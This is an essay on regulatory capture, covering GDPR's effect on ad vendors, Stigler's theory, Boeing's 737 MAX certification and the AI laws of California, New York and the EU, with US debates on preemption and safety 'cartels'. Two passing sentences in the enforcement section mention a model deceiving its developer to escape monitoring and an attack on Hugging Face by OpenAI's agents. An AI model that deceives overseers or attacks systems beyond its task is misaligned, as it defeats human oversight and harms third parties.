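The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators could enforce from May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, measured its effect on the vendors that help websites show advertisements, play videos and count visitors. A browser contacts these vendors when it loads a page, so the researchers could see which ones each site used. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites while appearing to browse from France.

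A week after enforcement began, links between sites and vendors had fallen by 15 per cent. The vendor market was 17 per cent more concentrated, because sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those belonging to Google and Facebook. In advertising, links fell by 24 per cent and concentration rose by 25.3 per cent.

By the end of 2018 both totals had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have realised they could relax. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. They therefore put more weight on the sudden change in the first week.

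Compliance costs may not have been the main cause. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have thought that large vendors were better or less likely to get them into legal trouble. A rule can favour large companies even if small ones can afford to obey it, because customers trust well-known companies to comply.

The study supports the claim that rules can hurt small firms, but it does not show that rules shift work to careless firms, because it measured vendors' market shares and not how well they protected people's data.

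A rule can favour large firms and still benefit the public. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about American drug approval and the 2010 banking reforms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Testing a new drug costs a small innovator proportionally more than an established company, and the banking rules led many smaller banks to close, but the public may still be better off with tested drugs and safer banks.

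### Stigler's theory of regulation

In September 2026 President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The Chicago economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that industries ask for regulation that makes them richer.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A government is useful to an industry because it can force people to act against their will, which no company can do. Stigler listed four favours an industry may want: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (as when butter makers want to suppress margarine), and fixed prices.

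Subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of the money, so an industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Lorry operators applied for more than 5,000 federal licences a year, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while freight grew.

Industries can win rules that favour them because the people who pay for those rules barely notice the cost. Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per American. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner with millions at stake would hire lobbyists. A small group of producers can also organise more easily than millions of consumers. Stigler took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

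Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to them. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more lorries and where trains mostly made long journeys, on which lorries competed poorly. But limits were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials just wanted to protect the roads.

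### What Stigler's theory leaves out

A critic writing in ProMarket objects to Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" benefits the regulated industry, because a few telling cases can't establish what most regulation does. Stigler accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industries they cover, but he called them exceptional. His theory also has trouble explaining why Congress later deregulated airlines in 1978 and road haulage in 1980, although most of the big companies in both industries wanted to keep the old rules.

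Stigler's evidence that regulation favours the largest companies was mixed, although people often cite him to show that it does. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. He also noted that public procedures cause expensive delays and give powerful outsiders a say in an industry's decisions, so an industry that asks for regulation can end up with rules it dislikes.

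Stigler's mechanism can also stop a rule from being passed. If a safety law would cause a few companies to lose a great deal and each voter to gain a little, the companies will fight harder against it than voters will fight for it. An industry can benefit as much from a bill that fails with little publicity as from a licence that keeps out competitors, and voters are less likely to notice the failed bill. For example, opposition from Meta and Nvidia may have helped stall the order that would have put an AI standards body under federal oversight.

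### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Industry can still capture a system that combines public authority with private expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf. In the years before Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

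The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the aircraft down and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

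Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had known since 2012 that the software could cause serious danger if it activated by mistake. When this happened in a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

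Those employees acted on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing also had strong commercial reasons to play down the software. It was racing to match a new Airbus and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

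The FAA knew too little about MCAS to notice what was missing. Its managers had also overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. Delegation had still worked reasonably well for decades, and before April 2018 large American airlines had gone more than nine years without a passenger dying in an accident. The FAA could not have hired enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. But a regulator that delegates too much may lose the knowledge it needs to supervise the delegated work.

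After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who does certification work on its behalf at large aircraft manufacturers, and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with that work. These employees still review their own company's aircraft, whereas the nuclear industry's peer reviewers come from other companies' plants.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act are the main binding rules on advanced AI models in the United States and Europe. Whether they cover a developer depends partly on how many calculations it used to train its model. The threshold in California and New York is 10²⁶ operations, which only the largest training runs had reached by 2025. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵.

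| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger), protect whistleblowers; large developers also publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 2026 |
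| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above both the 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data; above the threshold, also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

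Illinois has gone further than California or New York by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, under SB 315. According to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, OpenAI has urged Congress to build on state laws including SB 315, which Anthropic also supports.

The two revenue thresholds exempt nearly every small company from writing a framework. If the paperwork costs $3 million, as in the earlier example, a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue spends 0.6 per cent of that revenue on it. The EU has no such threshold, so a young company with an unusually large model has the same basic duties as Google, although officials must by law take a company's size into account.

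A company's revenue is a good measure of what it can afford, but not of how dangerous it is. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue yet could train a leading model without having to publish a framework in California or New York. California would still require it to report critical incidents, which partly closes the gap.

### Do the laws ask for anything new?

Careful developers had to change little to comply with California's law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the law existed, and Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025 partly because it would make the leading companies' existing practices compulsory. For these companies, the law mainly added incident reports to the state and possible fines for breaking their own promises. It required more changes from developers that had published little.

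Such a law largely avoids the problem the careful-actor argument describes, because careful developers have hardly any reason to give up work that careless ones could then take over. But the law may also have only a modest effect, since each company writes its own framework and a careless developer can comply by writing one that promises little and following it.

The EU requires more, including summaries of training data, which leading developers did not usually publish before its law. Developers that disobey also risk far larger fines. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which is $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million for a violation. The GDPR also bases fines on worldwide revenue, and after it took effect, sites with only a few European visitors dropped more vendors than sites with many. Johnson and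 colleagues suspect this was because those sites had little European business to lose but faced fines based on their whole revenue. An AI developer in that position might stay out of Europe.

New York legislators passed a bill in June 2025 that was much stricter than the final law. It allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the fines by 90 percent, dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. A developer that complies with California's law therefore has much less extra work to do in New York than it would if the two laws were unrelated.

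### Enforcement so far

These laws have only a short enforcement record. New York's has not yet taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

An early dispute under California's law began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and, having written the framework, could also explain what it meant. It said the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it had no evidence the model could do the latter.

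The law's definition of a critical incident is narrow too. It covers losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have argued that it did not have to report the attack to the state.

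### Who complains about state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from writing such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit their access to some federal funds. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that one aim was to spare start-ups from following many states' rules, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, also warned that inconsistent rules could be particularly expensive for small businesses and lead some services to leave certain states, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

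This worry is reasonable for laws on chatbots or age checks, which can apply to any company with a website, but it is a poor objection to catastrophic-risk laws that apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Utah's legislature considered such a bill in 2026, and its heaviest duties had the same thresholds as California's. The White House still called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Sparing small companies was not enough to satisfy the administration, whatever its reasons were.

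A single federal law would help companies of every size, but it matters whether states could still set stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding duties for developers on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. A large developer would gain most from a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws.

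### The bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

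The bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. The bill went well beyond the state laws because the government, rather than the developer, would have decided what counted as safe enough.

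Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports arguments for and against the bill. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would voluntarily regulate themselves or maximise shareholders' profit. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted a role for independent judges and a solution to differing state laws, and he opposed acting hastily while the United States was competing with China.

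Cruz was also negotiating his own bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) had described a draft that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Developers could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

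Cruz's request for judges has some merit, since a court could check an official who favoured the president's friends. But court cases take time, and a company with good lawyers might use the delay to release its model.

One senator's objection does not show that most of the Senate opposed the bill. On 16 September, Republican Rand Paul had used the same procedure to stop a bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to install a way to shut down their models. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software. Bills that apply only above a high threshold of computing power avoid most of that problem.

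The November elections gave Democrats majorities of 56 to 44 in the next Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats would still need some Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and probably the signature of a president who has said that existing law is enough.

### Is safety an excuse to shut out rivals?

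In September 2026, just after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA quotes him as saying that everyone agreed AI needed guardrails, but the dispute was over who wrote them and whose interests they protected.

His co-founder Nick Frosst gave the economic argument in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. He said a blanket slowdown arranged in private would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best ones, a gap that would remain if everyone stopped.

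Whether he is right depends on the kind of slowdown. If every developer has to stop where it is, the leader keeps its lead, but if developers have to stop only at a certain level of dangerous capability, the companies behind can catch up. Gomez and Frosst have a strong case against a general freeze but a weak one against limits that apply only at the frontier. They also have a commercial interest, because Cohere would gain if its larger rivals had to stop and it did not.

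The companies reply that they need to coordinate because competition makes them hurry. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a conference that it was "great for our industry" to come together and make sure it had enough time to work safely. The companies can also point out that OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to exempt smaller developers.

Customers have also objected. In September, four people who use AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. They will have to prove that there was an agreement, and the fact that several chief executives publicly praised the same essay may not be enough.

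If there was an agreement, the companies may not be able to defend it by saying that it made AI safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety. Companies can generally lobby for a law that hurts their competitors, though, as the Court established in a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against lorries.

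American antitrust law discourages AI companies from privately agreeing to slow down, but they can lobby for a law that would slow them all down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to regulate themselves, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. That is good advice for a company acting alone, but several acting together could face expensive antitrust cases. One proposal in Congress would waive antitrust law so that they could coordinate on safety standards.

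Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to obtain rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", Baker Botts reports. He would rather enforce existing laws. His concern fits Stigler's theory well, but the state laws passed so far are a weak barrier to competition, since they exempt most newcomers and cost the rest little. Requiring a licence before training a large model would be a stronger barrier, because whoever controlled the licences would decide who could compete.

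### Capture by private and public rule-makers

When companies write their own rules, the most likely problem is that the rules will be too lax. The members of an industry body all want low costs, and the people an accident would harm have no vote. The body has less power to keep out competitors, since a company that does not need its approval can ignore it. That changes if insurers or large customers refuse to deal with companies the body has not approved.

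A captured government can harm competition more than a private body can, because it can make it a crime to compete without a licence. But its rules are usually easier for outsiders to challenge. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and defend the result in court, and voters can replace the politicians in charge. A private body can meet in private and doesn't have to explain its decisions. The government loses much of this advantage when it makes informal deals, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

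A Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift" on the board of an industry-funded regulator. Even if public members hold a majority, their interests can change until the board no longer puts the public first. It proposes that money from AI companies should not fund decisions about what "safe" means. The companies could instead pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use.

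This separation would be especially useful for the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. If the body were voluntary and lenient, it would mainly be a wasted opportunity. But Hassabis wanted such a scheme to become compulsory eventually. If Congress made the body's approval compulsory without changing who ran it, the largest developers could gain legal control over which rivals enter the market. Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would seek that kind of control.
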